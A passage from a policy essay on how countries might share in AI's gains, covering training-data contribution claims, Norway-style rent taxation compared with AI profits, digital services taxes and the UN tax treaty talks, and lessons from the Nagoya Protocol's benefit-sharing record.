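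Tracing contributions is hard too. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) points out that no single person's brain recordings can support an AI system, but recordings from tens of thousands of people can support a very valuable one. Kandpal and Raffel note that most web pages carry no machine-readable record of who wrote them, let alone a way to pay that person. Paying whole countries might avoid this problem, but someone would still have to measure what each country contributed.

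Language gives a rough measure of the share a country could claim. By that measure, Ethiopia and Germany would have very different claims, though neither has a frontier developer. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports that 5.9% of websites were in German in August 2026. If German made up the same share of a dataset worth $10 billion at Kandpal and Raffel's rates, its writers' share would be $590 million, or about $7 for each person in Germany.

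*AfriqueLLM* (2026) counts 989 million tokens of Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages, in three large text collections. Even if each token is counted as a whole word, which overstates the number of words, the same rate gives $2.1 million, less than two cents for each Ethiopian. Adding all the Somali text, most of it probably from outside Ethiopia, brings the total to only $5.9 million. For Bambara, the most widely spoken language in Mali, the rate gives about $234,000 on the 109 million tokens that *The African Languages Lab* (2025) reports.

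These sums are only illustrations, because a developer's private data may differ from public collections and because language is a poor guide to nationality. Ethiopian scientists publish in English, for example, and much French text comes from Africa. But correcting for these problems would not close the gap. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that all African languages together made up less than 0.5% of a large collection of non-English web documents, against 7% for French and 13.3% for Russian. A fund that paid countries according to how much data they contributed would therefore send most of its money to countries that are already fairly rich.

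Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that sharing benefits with everyone is the practical answer because nobody can measure each person's contribution in detail. Language data weakens that argument, since it allows at least a rough ranking of contributions. Their better reply is that people who contributed only a little still deserve something, though for Ethiopia that might be very little.

People whose languages are scarce in the data also tend to get worse AI. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, averaged 81 in English and 67 across 14 African languages on seven tasks that Azime and colleagues analysed. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. Scarce data therefore weakens Ethiopia's claim based on contribution but strengthens its claim based on need.

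Biological data could produce a different ranking, because many poorer tropical countries have a great variety of species. *Large Looting Models*, an advocacy essay by Thomas, reports that the genetic model Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from more than 100,000 species. The essay notes that the agreement behind the Cali Fund lists AI companies among those that should pay for using digital genetic data. It suggests this may be the first time a UN decision has recognised that AI companies should pay for training data, though governments can only ask for the money.

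Payments for training text have so far gone to authors and publishers. The largest is a settlement of about $1.5 billion between Anthropic and book authors, and Williams puts the total going back to the people who made the commons in the low billions. India's courts are considering a news agency's case against OpenAI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes the Delhi High Court's ruling as the first in India on whether training on copyrighted material breaks the law, but the order is interim (Hindustan Times, *No news content for AI-training without licences*, 2026).

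A government committee was meanwhile preparing papers on AI and copyright. The second was due by February 2026 but had still not appeared in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Even if the news agency won, India itself would receive no payment. A country would need a further law to collect payment on behalf of everyone whose work went unpaid.

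### Compensation for harm

A claim for compensation requires an injury, an identifiable party that caused it, and a rule that this party must repair it. Resource law has enforced such claims mainly for people living where companies dig or log. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), one of the cases that Morgera examines, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Suriname must share the benefits of logging and mining with a tribal people on whose land it had granted concessions. The claimants could identify the land, the projects and the government responsible. Ranganathan reports a suggestion that the International Seabed Authority spend mining income on repairing the damage from mining, so compensation could even replace sharing on the seabed.

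Harm from AI is hard to trace. If a call center in Nairobi closes, its clients may have bought a chatbot, moved to a cheaper country or lost business themselves. Courts also rarely award compensation to people who lose customers to a better product. Carmakers, for example, did not have to compensate carriage makers. The World Bank has found that ChatGPT has displaced more work in rich countries than in poor ones, which further weakens the case for compensation for now.

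Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also mention the possibility that developers may owe payment for exposing people to risk, even before any damage occurs. Their broader argument, about economic institutions, is that trade rules often protect industries in rich countries while destabilising those in poor ones, and that everyone who benefits from an unjust system has some duty to repair it. This argument doesn't require AI to have hurt anyone, but for the same reason it applies to banks and carmakers as much as to AI companies.

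### The makers' claim and the incentive to invent

The obvious objection to all these claims is that the people who built AI own it. They did the work, took the risk and paid for the chips, and Article 27 also protects authors' interests in what they produce. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that property gives everyone else a duty to keep off it, and that one person's labour does not by itself explain why strangers should have that duty. They accept that makers may deserve more than other people, and reject only a claim to keep the whole benefit.

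The training-data argument is a sharper reply. If making something gives a person ownership of it, novelists own their novels, and AI companies need their permission to train on them. The companies' best response is probably that training resembles reading, and a doctor who learned from library books does not owe the authors a share of her salary. A large part of what courts have to decide is whether a machine that reads nearly everything and competes with the authors it reads should have the same freedom.

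The other objection is that sharing weakens the incentive to invent. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the Delhi High Court accepted a version of this, holding that developing language models would become economically unviable if training required licences from many sources. Kandpal and Raffel's figures lend this some support. At their rates, the training text would have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten developers they examined, and more than all of it for three. But AI revenue has since grown enormously, and a one-time bill of $10 billion would now be about an eighth of Anthropic's annual revenue run rate.

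Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with two inventions to show what sharing can achieve. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, kept their obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations while mothers and babies died. Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt free from 1959, and the belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States. The seat belt does not settle whether sharing weakens the incentive to invent, because Volvo still earned its money from cars, while an AI company that gave away its model might have little left to sell.

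The strength of the objection depends on how much of AI's profit is economic rent, which a government can tax without driving investors away.

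## Economic rent: why oil can be taxed heavily and whether AI profits can

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, yet the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) puts that year's investment in the country's petroleum industry at about 283 billion kroner, roughly $28 billion at ten kroner to the dollar. Few businesses would stay in a country that took so much of their profit, but oil companies do because much of their income is economic rent, and the 22% they keep is still enough to make investing worthwhile. The Norwegian government's *Overview of the tax system* accordingly recommends taxing petroleum and hydropower rent before using taxes that change what people choose to produce or buy.

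### What makes an oil field easy to tax

A company that dislikes Norway's terms can stop exploring there, but it cannot move an oil field to a lower-tax country such as Ireland. Officials can measure output because operators already have to meter the oil that leaves by pipeline and tanker.

Oil also has a public price, which matters because producers often sell to their own subsidiaries and could shrink their Norwegian profit by selling cheaply to a refinery they own elsewhere. To counter this, a Petroleum Price Council sets "norm prices" from market information, according to Norwegian Petroleum's official guide, *The petroleum tax system* (2025). Companies must use these prices to calculate their tax on oil, whatever price they charged.

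Finally, the state owns the oil, so it can reserve part of a field for itself when it grants a licence. With such a direct stake, the state pays its share of the costs and receives the same share of the income. According to Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* (2025), the state held direct stakes in 44 producing fields and owned 67% of the oil company Equinor at the end of 2024. Of the 656 billion kroner the government expected from petroleum in 2025, 373 billion was tax, 239 billion came from direct stakes and 35 billion from Equinor's dividends.

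### One barrel at two prices

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at a combined rate of 78% and charges no royalty. The ordinary company tax takes 22%, and a special tax takes 71.8% of what remains.

In the earlier example, a barrel sells for $70 and costs $30 to produce. If the whole $30 is running costs from the same year, the company tax takes 22% of the $40 profit, or $8.80. The special tax takes 71.8% of the remaining $31.20, or $22.40. The state collects $31.20 in total, and the company keeps $8.80. The table compares this with two royalties and shows what happens if the price halves.

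| | Barrel sells for $70 | Barrel sells for $35 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before tax | $40.00 | $5.00 |
| **Norwegian tax:** state receives | $31.20 | $3.90 |
| Company keeps | $8.80 | $1.10 |
| **20% royalty:** state receives | $14.00 | $7.00 |
| Company keeps | $26.00 | –$2.00 |
| **45% royalty:** state receives | $31.50 | $15.75 |
| Company keeps | $8.50 | –$10.75 |

Under the Norwegian tax the company still makes money at $35 a barrel, so it keeps pumping. Under a 20% royalty it receives $28 for a barrel that costs $30 to produce, so it would do better to stop. A royalty high enough to match Norway's revenue at $70 would cause the company a much larger loss at $35. The drawback of the Norwegian tax is that the state bears most of the fall in price. Its income per barrel drops by seven-eighths, while income from a royalty would drop by only half if the company kept producing.

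A direct stake adds to the state's take. If the state owned 30% of the field, it would receive $12 of the $40 profit as an owner and 78% of the other $28 as tax, for a total of $33.84. It would also have paid 30% of the costs.

A royalty brings in money sooner than a profit tax because it starts with the first barrel sold. Norway lets companies deduct all their investment against the special tax in the year they make it, and refunds the special-tax value of a loss the year after. An offshore field takes years to build, so for years the state pays out money or gives up tax on the company's other fields, and recovers it once the oil flows. A rich government can wait for the revenue more easily than a poor one.

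A royalty also requires less information than a rent tax, because officials must check the quantity and price but not every cost the company claims. Boadway and Keen (2013) find that a government's limited information can justify using both taxes. They also find that a royalty, unlike a rent tax, gives a government reason to promise one rate before companies invest and set another afterwards.

Norway's petroleum tax has been largely stable. KPMG's *A Guide to Norwegian Petroleum Taxation* (2018) reports that the system did not change in response to either the high oil prices up to mid-2014 or the steep fall that followed. In June 2020, in response to the pandemic, parliament gave companies extra deductions to keep investment going, and in 2022 it made the immediate deduction of investment permanent.

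Norway's 2026 budget allows a rough check of this arithmetic. Offshore Engineer's *Norway O&G Revenue Forecast Jumps 30% for '26* (2026) reports that between October and May the government raised its assumed oil price for the year from $67 to $91 a barrel. Its estimate of the state's petroleum income rose from 521 to 686 billion kroner, or 32%, whereas tax on a barrel that costs $30 to produce would have risen by 65%. The estimate probably rose less partly because companies pay some of each year's tax the following year.

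### Where the rent in AI sits

Frontier AI lacks most of what makes oil easy to tax. A company cannot move a data center once it is built, but it can assign the legal rights to a trained model, which is a set of files, to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Developers meter tokens to bill their customers, but a foreign tax office sees at best the payments, and may not recognise AI sold as part of an office-software subscription. Although list prices are public, there is no market price for checking the fee that one subsidiary pays another for the right to sell a model, because no independent company buys the same licence. A state without an AI industry also does not own the models, as discussed in relation to title.

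It is also hard to tell who earns the rent. Part of a $20 chatbot subscription goes to the model's developer, part to the cloud company whose data centers run it, and part to the makers of the chips inside. The most rent should go to the companies whose buyers have the fewest alternatives. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, judges that the markets for specialised chips, cloud computing and access to frontier models are all closer to oligopoly, where there are only a few sellers, than to full competition. Application developers probably earn less rent, since anyone can pay to use a model and build an application on it.

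A developer can have huge sales and earn no rent if its suppliers charge enough. Anthropic, for example, has committed to buy and lease computing capacity, and its payments will be other companies' revenue. A tax on model developers alone could therefore miss most of the rent, and so might the Windfall Clause.

Competition from open-weight models shortens the life of any rent developers earn. Suppose a developer charges $5 for a million tokens that cost $2 to produce, and six months later an open-weight model can do the same work. Any cloud company can then offer that model for a little over $2. Customers who need only that level of ability stop paying $5, so the $3 margin lasts about as long as the developer's lead. An oil field, by contrast, can stay profitable for decades, and a rival's discovery reduces the value of its oil only by lowering the world price.

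Part of the $3 was not rent either, because the developer needed it to recover the cost of training the model. Economists call such income quasi-rent. Taxing it away would not reduce what the existing model can do, but it would weaken the incentive to train the next one. This is the most precise form of the incentive objection to sharing, and it applies less to a chipmaker or developer that keeps high margins for many years after recovering its costs.

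### Losses and shifted profits

Norway deals with this problem by letting companies deduct exploration and investment costs. The same rule would raise nothing from AI developers while they spend more than they earn. An imaginary developer with $80 billion of sales, $40 billion of running costs and $60 billion spent on training new models would lose $20 billion. It would owe no tax, and under Norway's special tax the state would refund more than half of the loss. A 3% tax on sales would collect $2.4 billion from the same company and add to its loss. Oil states face the same choice between taxing profits and taxing sales, but a state without an AI industry has little reason to help pay for a foreign company's losses, so a tax on sales suits it better.

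Shares in AI companies are also slow to pay out. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, an opinion essay on the Sanders plan, that technology companies reinvest their profits and pay small dividends, so a government would mostly have to sell its shares to get cash. Norway's stakes in oil fields, by contrast, pay out each year as the fields produce. A fund could sell a few AI shares every year, but it would then give up some of its votes and future gains.

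Even a profitable developer may show little profit in the countries where its customers live. Nayebi expects AI rents to be mobile across borders, because licences, cloud contracts and the location of intellectual property all affect where a company appears to earn its money. Companies in other industries commonly shift profits in this way. Bajpai (2026), in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, cites an estimate from the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, that multinational companies and wealthy individuals avoid $480 billion of tax a year, $311 billion of it by companies. Lower-income countries lose $47 billion of the total, which equals 49% of their public health budgets, while rich countries' losses equal 9% of theirs.

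More than 135 countries agreed on a remedy in 2021. One part, which has stalled, would have moved some taxing rights over the largest companies to the countries where their customers are. The other part is a minimum tax of 15%. If a company pays less than that in one country, other countries where it operates can collect the difference.

In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups headquartered in the United States from this collection by other countries, because the United States has its own minimum taxes. A country can still top up the tax on profits that an American company books within its borders. The exemption directly costs a country like Ethiopia little, because the rules divided the uncollected tax according to where a company has staff and physical assets, and a company that sells chatbots to Ethiopians from abroad has neither in Ethiopia.

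### Taxes a country can levy on its own

Most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or factory. The University of Nairobi (2025) points out that this rule suits an older kind of business, and that countries now want the right to tax services their people use even when the provider has no physical presence there. A country can avoid the rule by taxing the sale instead of the profit. The table shows what three such taxes would raise, at illustrative rates, if a million people each paid foreign AI companies $20 a month, a total of $240 million a year.

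| Tax | How it works | Yield per year |
|---|---|---|
| 15% consumption tax | The company adds the tax to the customer's bill | $36 million |
| 3% digital services tax | The company pays a share of its local revenue | $7.2 million |
| 10% withholding tax | The customer keeps back part of the payment and sends it to the tax office | Up to $24 million |

The consumption tax raises the most revenue but captures the least rent. If the company leaves its price at $20, the nurse in Ethiopia pays $23 and bears the whole tax herself. The company bears part of it only if it lowers its price to keep her as a customer. Local sellers pay the same tax, so it is hard to portray as an attack on American companies, although President Trump has complained about Europe's version too.

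A withholding tax works when a bank or ministry pays an invoice, but works badly when many individuals pay by card, unless card companies collect it. Treaties may also limit or forbid it.

A digital services tax is in effect a royalty on sales, and it has drawn the most resistance. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks. India had ended its levy on online advertising that April. On June 26, 2026, Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes such a tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade agreements (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*, 2026). By then, about half of the European members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had proposed, announced or introduced one. Trump's threat came a day after the European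 Union ratified a trade deal with the United States, and the EU did not yield (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026).

The European Union can resist because it is a very large market. A small country would weigh $7.2 million in tax against the risk of a tariff that doubled the price of everything it sells to Americans. If it exports even $100 million of coffee or clothing to the United States, the tax is probably not worth that risk. Its power to tax AI therefore depends on its trade with the host state as well as on its own laws.

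### The UN tax talks

Countries that are too small to resist alone have turned to the United Nations. In 2022 the African Group, a bloc of 54 states led by Nigeria, proposed the resolution that led to negotiations on a UN tax treaty. Negotiators are now drafting a framework convention with two protocols, one of which covers cross-border services. The services protocol would let a country tax payments for digital services even if the seller has no physical presence there, according to PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026). Developing countries have asked for the protocol to name AI services explicitly. The draft convention also lists users and data among the factors that may decide which country can tax. If that wording stays in the final text, it could give the contribution argument a place in tax law.

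The main dispute is whether to tax gross payments or net profit. Suppose a Kenyan company pays $100 for a service on which the foreign seller makes $5. A 10% tax on the payment takes $10, twice the seller's profit. Taxing only the $5 would be fairer to the seller, but Kenya's tax office would have to find out how much profit the seller made. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports that many OECD countries reject the gross method. The draft's alternative would tax "a reasonable allocation of profits". Switzerland and France found it unpredictable, and Kenya thought it legally unsound and easy to abuse. Negotiators face the same choice between a royalty and a profit tax that arises with oil, but they have no equivalent of the meter that measures oil output or the norm price used to value it.

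Negotiators began a session in Nairobi on November 30, 2026 that runs until December 10. They plan three more in 2027 and aim to send the texts to the General Assembly in September 2027. If they cannot reach consensus, they will decide by majority. Some European delegates have responded by asking for the right to choose which of their existing treaties the services protocol would change.

The United States left the talks in February 2025 and says it will reject the result. A country that has no tax treaty with the United States can already tax American companies under its own law, so the convention would be useful to it partly because other countries would join. The United States could punish one small country for an AI tax at little cost to American consumers, but punishing fifty at once would cost them more. This is an inference, and it assumes the fifty would act together.

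### How capable AI would have to be

Nayebi models how productive AI must become before governments could fund a large public benefit from it. The target is a payment of $12,000 a year to every American adult, about 11% of national output. Nayebi chose this target only because it is demanding, and does not recommend the payment.

The model divides the economy into tasks that machines can do and tasks that need people. Four quantities matter most:

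- **Capability** is the productivity of AI on the tasks machines can do, where 1 is the level of automation before AI.
- **Public capture** (Θ) is the share of AI income that government obtains through taxes or ownership. Nayebi sets it at 14.5%, from the effective rate of American corporate tax.
- **Cost share** (c) is the part of that income which goes on computing, safety and compliance. The central assumption is 60%.
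- **Automation share** is the proportion of tasks that machines can do, which stays fixed at 42%.

Nayebi also assumes that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so human work remains a bottleneck however good the machines become. With *b* as the size of the payment relative to national output, and S as the share of output that goes to the owners of automated capital when capability is 1, the required capability is:

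threshold = (b ÷ (Θ × (1 – c) × S))^0.66

Nayebi's figures make S about 0.14. The sum in brackets is then 0.11 ÷ (0.145 × 0.40 × 0.14), or about 13.5. Raising it to the power of 0.66 gives 5.6, so AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive on these tasks as automation was before it. If government captured a third of AI income, this threshold would fall to 3.2. Further increases in capture would lower it by less and less, and Nayebi concludes that governments could gain most of the benefit without nationalising AI companies. Market concentration also lowers the threshold, because a few firms charging high prices earn more income for government to tax, though Nayebi warns that this does not make monopoly desirable.

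The thresholds are less certain than the general argument. At today's rate of capture, government would receive 14.5% of the 40% of AI income left after costs, or 5.8 cents per dollar of AI income. To raise 11% of national output at that rate, AI income would have to be 190% of national output, which is impossible. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for the other rates that Nayebi uses.

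| Rate of public capture | Nayebi's threshold | AI income needed, as a share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (United Arab Emirates' company tax) | 7.7 | 306% |
| 14.5% (United States, effective) | 5.6 | 190% |
| 22% (Norway's ordinary company tax) | 4.2 | 125% |
| 29.7% (Japan, large companies) | 3.5 | 93% |
| 33% (Nayebi's benchmark) | 3.2 | 83% |

No amount of capability would fund the payment unless government captured at least 27.5% of AI income. That strengthens Nayebi's case for raising public capture but undermines the claim that a government could wait for better AI instead. The way capability enters the output equation is also a problem, because higher capability with the same capital and labour reduces total output. The result comes from a growing share of income going to the owners of machines, not from a richer economy.

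Nayebi's figures describe the United States, where many AI companies book their profits. For a country that imports AI, the paper suggests, the tax rate matters less than withholding, reporting rules and audits that stop companies from booking the profit elsewhere. If a company spends 60% of its revenue on costs, a 3% digital services tax takes 7.5% of its profit, and a 10% withholding tax takes 25%. If the company spends everything it earns, its investors or customers bear the tax.

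## Payment in return for access: the Nagoya Protocol

A government that controls something a company needs can withhold it until the company agrees to share what it earns. This lets the government act before the company has sold anything, whereas a tax applies only afterwards. The Nagoya Protocol gives states this power over genetic resources. It took effect in 2014 and had 142 parties by March 2026, though the United States has joined neither the protocol nor its parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD).

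### From consent to payment

States are sovereign over their genetic resources, so the *Nagoya Protocol* (2025 edition from FCDO, the British foreign ministry) requires anyone who wants to use them to get the state's permission, unless the state has waived that requirement. "Use" means research and development on the material's genetic or biochemical make-up. A company that imports Ethiopian coffee beans to roast them needs no permission, but a laboratory that wants to study the plant's genes generally does.

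Lawyers call this permission prior informed consent. The applicant tells a national authority what it wants to collect and why, and the authority must give a clear written decision. If an Indigenous or local community has a legal right to grant access, it must also agree.

The applicant also negotiates the mutually agreed terms, a contract with the provider that can cover payments, patents, transfers to other users and what happens if the purpose of the research changes. One Ethiopian agreement combined an upfront payment of $50,000, a licence fee of $2,000 a year and a royalty of 3.5% of net profits, according to the CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026).

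The authority then issues a permit and publishes it on the Access and Benefit-sharing Clearing-House website. Publication turns the permit into an internationally recognised certificate of compliance. The certificate names the provider, the user and the material, and serves as evidence in other countries that the user has consent and a contract.

The last step happens in the country where the research takes place. Each party must take measures to ensure that laboratories and companies in its territory obtained foreign material with consent and a contract. To help, it designates checkpoints, offices that collect information from users and pass it to the country of origin. Some parties use patent offices or border posts. The European Union asks users for one declaration during research and another at the final stage of product development.

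These checks mainly establish that a contract exists, not that the company has honoured it. If the company doesn't pay, the country of origin has to sue. The protocol requires other parties to make legal remedies available in such disputes, but no international body collects the money.

### One plant, from collection to sale

Suppose a botanist at a German university collects leaves from a shrub in Ethiopia and finds a compound that soothes skin. A cosmetics company turns the compound into a cream that earns $10 million in net profit a year. Under the terms of the Ethiopian agreement, the company would pay $50,000 at the start and $352,000 a year once the cream was selling, but Ethiopia could lose that income at any stage.

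| Stage | What should happen | How Ethiopia can lose its claim |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The botanist gets consent and a permit for academic research | She takes the leaves from an old botanical collection, or from the same species growing in Kenya |
| Research | The university declares the material to a German checkpoint | Nobody asks for the declaration, or Ethiopian officials do not answer German questions |
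| Change of purpose | The company negotiates a commercial contract with Ethiopia | The university passes on its results, and the company never contacts Ethiopia |
| Product development | The company files a second declaration | It develops the cream in a country that has not joined the protocol |
| Sale | The company pays 3.5% of its net profit | It reports little profit, and Ethiopia cannot afford a lawsuit abroad |

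The change of purpose may be the weakest point, because most permits are for non-commercial research. Governments have good reasons to make those permits easy to get. Malaysia, for example, lets academic researchers sign a declaration that they have no commercial intentions instead of negotiating a full benefit-sharing agreement. But a botanist often cannot know whether her discovery will be valuable, and several governments told the CBD Secretariat that they lack ways to monitor contracts when the intended use changes.

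Demanding commercial terms from every botanist could further reduce the collection of biological material. Lawson, Englezos and Rourke (2025), in *Access and benefit sharing biological materials for machines*, point to some evidence that national access laws have already reduced it.

Users can also avoid the rules by drawing on old collections. Some parties exempt material acquired before the convention took effect, and Costa Rica does not require consent for collections from before April 2007 whose origin is uncertain.

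Germany's experience shows that enforcement also depends on the country of origin. German officials fined users in two cases and accepted late paperwork in others. They had to drop some cases because officials in the country of origin never replied when asked whether their country's law applied.

### The record after twelve years

The CBD Secretariat compared the protocol's progress in February 2018 and March 2026. Its figures come mostly from governments' own reports.

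| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties to the protocol | 105 | 142 |
| Parties with access and benefit-sharing laws or policies | 75 | 110 |
| Parties with at least one checkpoint | 29 | 65 |
| Parties that have published certificates | 12 | 34 |
| Certificates published | 146 | 6,269 |
| Checkpoint reports published | 0 | 371 |

Governments have found it easier to pass laws than to track genetic material afterwards. Of the 110 parties with laws or policies, 44 said they needed more measures to fully carry out the protocol. Only 33 parties had checkpoints that received any information from users, and 15 had published a checkpoint report. Governments have issued about 24,253 permits, nearly four times the number of certificates, although some were export papers or other documents that would not qualify for a certificate.

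Only 19 parties reported finding and dealing with users who had broken the rules. This could mean that nearly everyone complies, but the small number of working checkpoints makes it at least as likely that few officials are looking for violations. Checking is also hard work, and British officials did not have the staff to read all 62,973 research projects, so they built an automated tool to screen for those that the protocol might cover.

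The payments have been small. Van Vooren and Gevrenova, lawyers at Covington & Burling, a firm that advises industry, reviewed 103 national reports filed in the first half of 2026. Of the 65 countries with access laws, 22 reported receiving money, about $54 million in total. About $4 million of that was for traditional knowledge, such as a community's knowledge of a plant's medical uses. The reports covered 8.5 years on average, so the 22 countries together received roughly $6 million a year.

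India received $35.1 million, or 65% of the total. India, Costa Rica, South Africa, Indonesia and Brazil together received about 92%. Even India's income was $4.2 million a year, about a third of a cent per Indian.

The CBD Secretariat reached nearly the same total, about $53 million from 23 parties, with $34.6 million going to India. Ten of the 23 parties received less than $100,000 each. The agreement between the two totals suggests the arithmetic is sound, but both rely largely on the same government reports, which used different currencies, periods and methods. The Secretariat had to take the midpoint between its lowest and highest readings of the figures.

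Some income is missing from both totals. South Africa left out payments that went directly to people who harvest plants, and South Korea does not disclose amounts, to protect companies' trade secrets. Ethiopia reported $71,022 but says its contracts were worth more when it signed them, because its currency has since lost value. Even if the true total were several times higher, it would be small for a worldwide system.

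Nobody knows how much companies should have paid, because they rarely disclose which products depend on which genetic resources. The $54 million might be a fair share of a small gain if few wild plants ever lead to profitable products, but if many do, companies have not paid most of what they owe.

### What compliance costs

Van Vooren and Gevrenova argue that companies do try to comply, and that compliance uses up money that could have gone to conservation. They estimate that a large company spends several hundred thousand to several million dollars a year complying with access laws, and that a few spend more than $10 million. Companies need staff and tracking systems to deal with more than a hundred national laws. If only ten companies spent $1 million each, their total costs would exceed what all 22 countries that reported payments received in a year.

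These estimates come from the firm's own legal practice, and the two lawyers publish no supporting data. Their clients would like simpler rules, and Van Vooren represents industry on the committee that steers the newer fund for genetic data. The sample is also probably skewed, because companies that ignore access laws have little reason to hire a law firm for help with compliance.

Other sources support the general complaint, however. According to the CBD Secretariat, users told governments that official information was often out of date, authorities were slow to answer, and every country's rules were different. Lawson and colleagues also describe rising complexity and cost.

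Governments have costs too. Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on administration between 2020 and May 2025, about 16% of all the money Brazil has reported receiving. The $315,000 excludes the cost of reviewing permits and enforcing the law.

High rates can also leave a country with nothing. Peru set the payment for using traditional knowledge at 15% of net sales and reported that users found this too high, which may have made it difficult to reach any agreements. Like an oil royalty, a charge on sales can exceed a product's profit. But unlike an oil company, which cannot get the same barrel elsewhere, a cosmetics company can choose another plant.

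### Digital sequence information and the loophole

The protocol's negotiators were thinking mainly of physical samples. Sequencing has since become routine, and scientists commonly post the results in public databases. Switzer, Morgera and colleagues explain in *What does the 2022 UN Biodiversity Summit outcome on digital sequence information* that this digital sequence information (DSI), rather than the sample, is now often the useful part of a genetic resource.

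This could happen with the Ethiopian shrub. The botanist publishes the sequence of the gene that makes the skin compound. A company downloads it, orders a synthetic copy of the gene and inserts it into yeast, which produces the compound. The company has never handled the plant or signed an agreement, and the botanist's contract with Ethiopia binds only her and her university.

Lawyers disagree about whether the protocol covers such data. Switzer, Morgera and other researchers argued in 2019 that it does. Even so, 14 of the 22 countries that reported payments have national laws that apply to DSI as well as to samples, according to Van Vooren and Gevrenova. Those laws are hard to enforce, because officials in Ethiopia, for example, have no way of knowing that a company in Boston has downloaded a file.

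Extending the consent rule to every download would create other problems. Many sequences are identical or nearly identical across species, so several countries could claim the same one. Researchers might also avoid data from countries with demanding rules. By 2022 the parties to the convention had accepted that tracking all DSI was not practical, and they agreed instead on a common fund, later named the Cali Fund. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) described the fund in October as nearly empty. CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, the president's draft decision for that month's conference, left national access laws in force, so a company that paid into the fund could still face separate claims.

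Poorer countries argue that open databases mostly help researchers in rich countries, because poorer countries often lack the laboratories and funding to turn public data into products. Supporters of open science reply that restricting the data would slow research everywhere, including work on diseases and crops that matter to poorer countries.

### The case for the protocol

Defenders of the protocol say it should not be judged by money. According to the CBD Secretariat, 59 parties, or 80% of those that require consent, received benefits such as research results, training or technology. Ethiopia reported that an agreement on East African sandalwood created more than 130 permanent jobs and paid for the electricity supply that gives one village running water all day. In Bhutan, communities received $29,096 of the $35,539 that users paid for traditional knowledge. These projects are small,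 and the governments reporting them had an interest in showing success, but the projects matter to the villages concerned.

India's income also reached more than 10,000 local biodiversity committees and 210 individuals, according to the Indian government. If the committees had received all of it, each would have got about $3,300 on average over the period.

The protocol has also strengthened the legal position of Indigenous peoples and local communities. By 2026, 73 parties had measures for sharing the benefits of traditional knowledge with the people who hold it, up from 41 in 2018. Van Vooren and Gevrenova, who criticize the system's finances, accept that the protocol was never only about money. But only ten parties reported any payment for traditional knowledge. In August 2026, IIFB's *Statement on behalf of the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity* (2026) expressed concern that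 progress in this area had been only moderate.

The other defence is that it is too early to judge. Thirty-seven countries joined after February 2018, many laws are recent, and a product can take years to develop. The CBD Secretariat expects benefits to spread as more countries put their laws into practice. That is plausible, but Costa Rica's long experience suggests that time alone may not be enough. Its first agreements, made with drug companies in the 1990s, have not produced significant benefits. Its more recent agreements cover cosmetics, plant medicines and food supplements, which reach the market sooner.

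The Secretariat acknowledges in its findings, which the IIFB reprinted with suggested changes, that the data do not yet show whether the new laws and institutions work.

### Contracts and copies in AI

An AI version of the protocol might require developers to get a country's consent before training on data from it. The rights to most text belong to its many authors, so a government would first need a law allowing it to negotiate on their behalf. This would be a bigger obstacle than the number of governments. If ten frontier developers each negotiated with 190 countries, they would need 1,900 contracts, which large companies could probably manage.

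Ethiopia cannot withhold text that developers already have, so it could set terms only for new material, such as its hospital records or recordings of Amharic speech. But a developer that found the terms too demanding might leave the data out, just as a cosmetics company can choose another plant. No country has tried the full system with AI, so these points are inferences from the genetic-resource record.

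If the developer did sign, the country would still have to show what its data had contributed. Lawson and colleagues examine this problem for AI models in biology. They identify three points at which genetic data can enter:

- **Training:** the data changes the model's internal settings, which affect every later result.
- **Testing:** the data helps developers check the model and adjust it.
- **Use:** a researcher feeds the data into the finished model to get a prediction.

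The link is easiest to see in the third case, because the researcher knows which data she entered. In training, each piece of data slightly changes numbers that millions of other pieces have also changed, and no record connects a particular output to a particular plant. Researchers are developing methods to explain how models reach their results, and Lawson and colleagues think these could help divide the benefits. But explanations of a complex model may be only partial, and experts have not agreed on what counts as sufficient.

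A simple alternative would be to divide payments by the amount of data, but that ignores how useful the data was. Suppose the company found the skin compound with a model like Evo 2, which was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. If the shrub's genome has one billion letters, it makes up about 0.01% of the training data. Ethiopia would then get about $38 a year from a $350,000 royalty, whether or not the model learned the crucial pattern from that genome.

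Lawson and colleagues expect that, without a reliable way to measure contributions, data owners will make broad claims on whatever a model produces. Each contract might also impose conditions on later products. Economists call this danger a "tragedy of the anti-commons", in which so many owners can block a resource that people use too little of it. Much of the data has no identifiable owner, so developers could never be sure they had settled every claim. The argument is theoretical and concerns biology, but it applies at least as strongly to a chatbot trained on billions of web pages.

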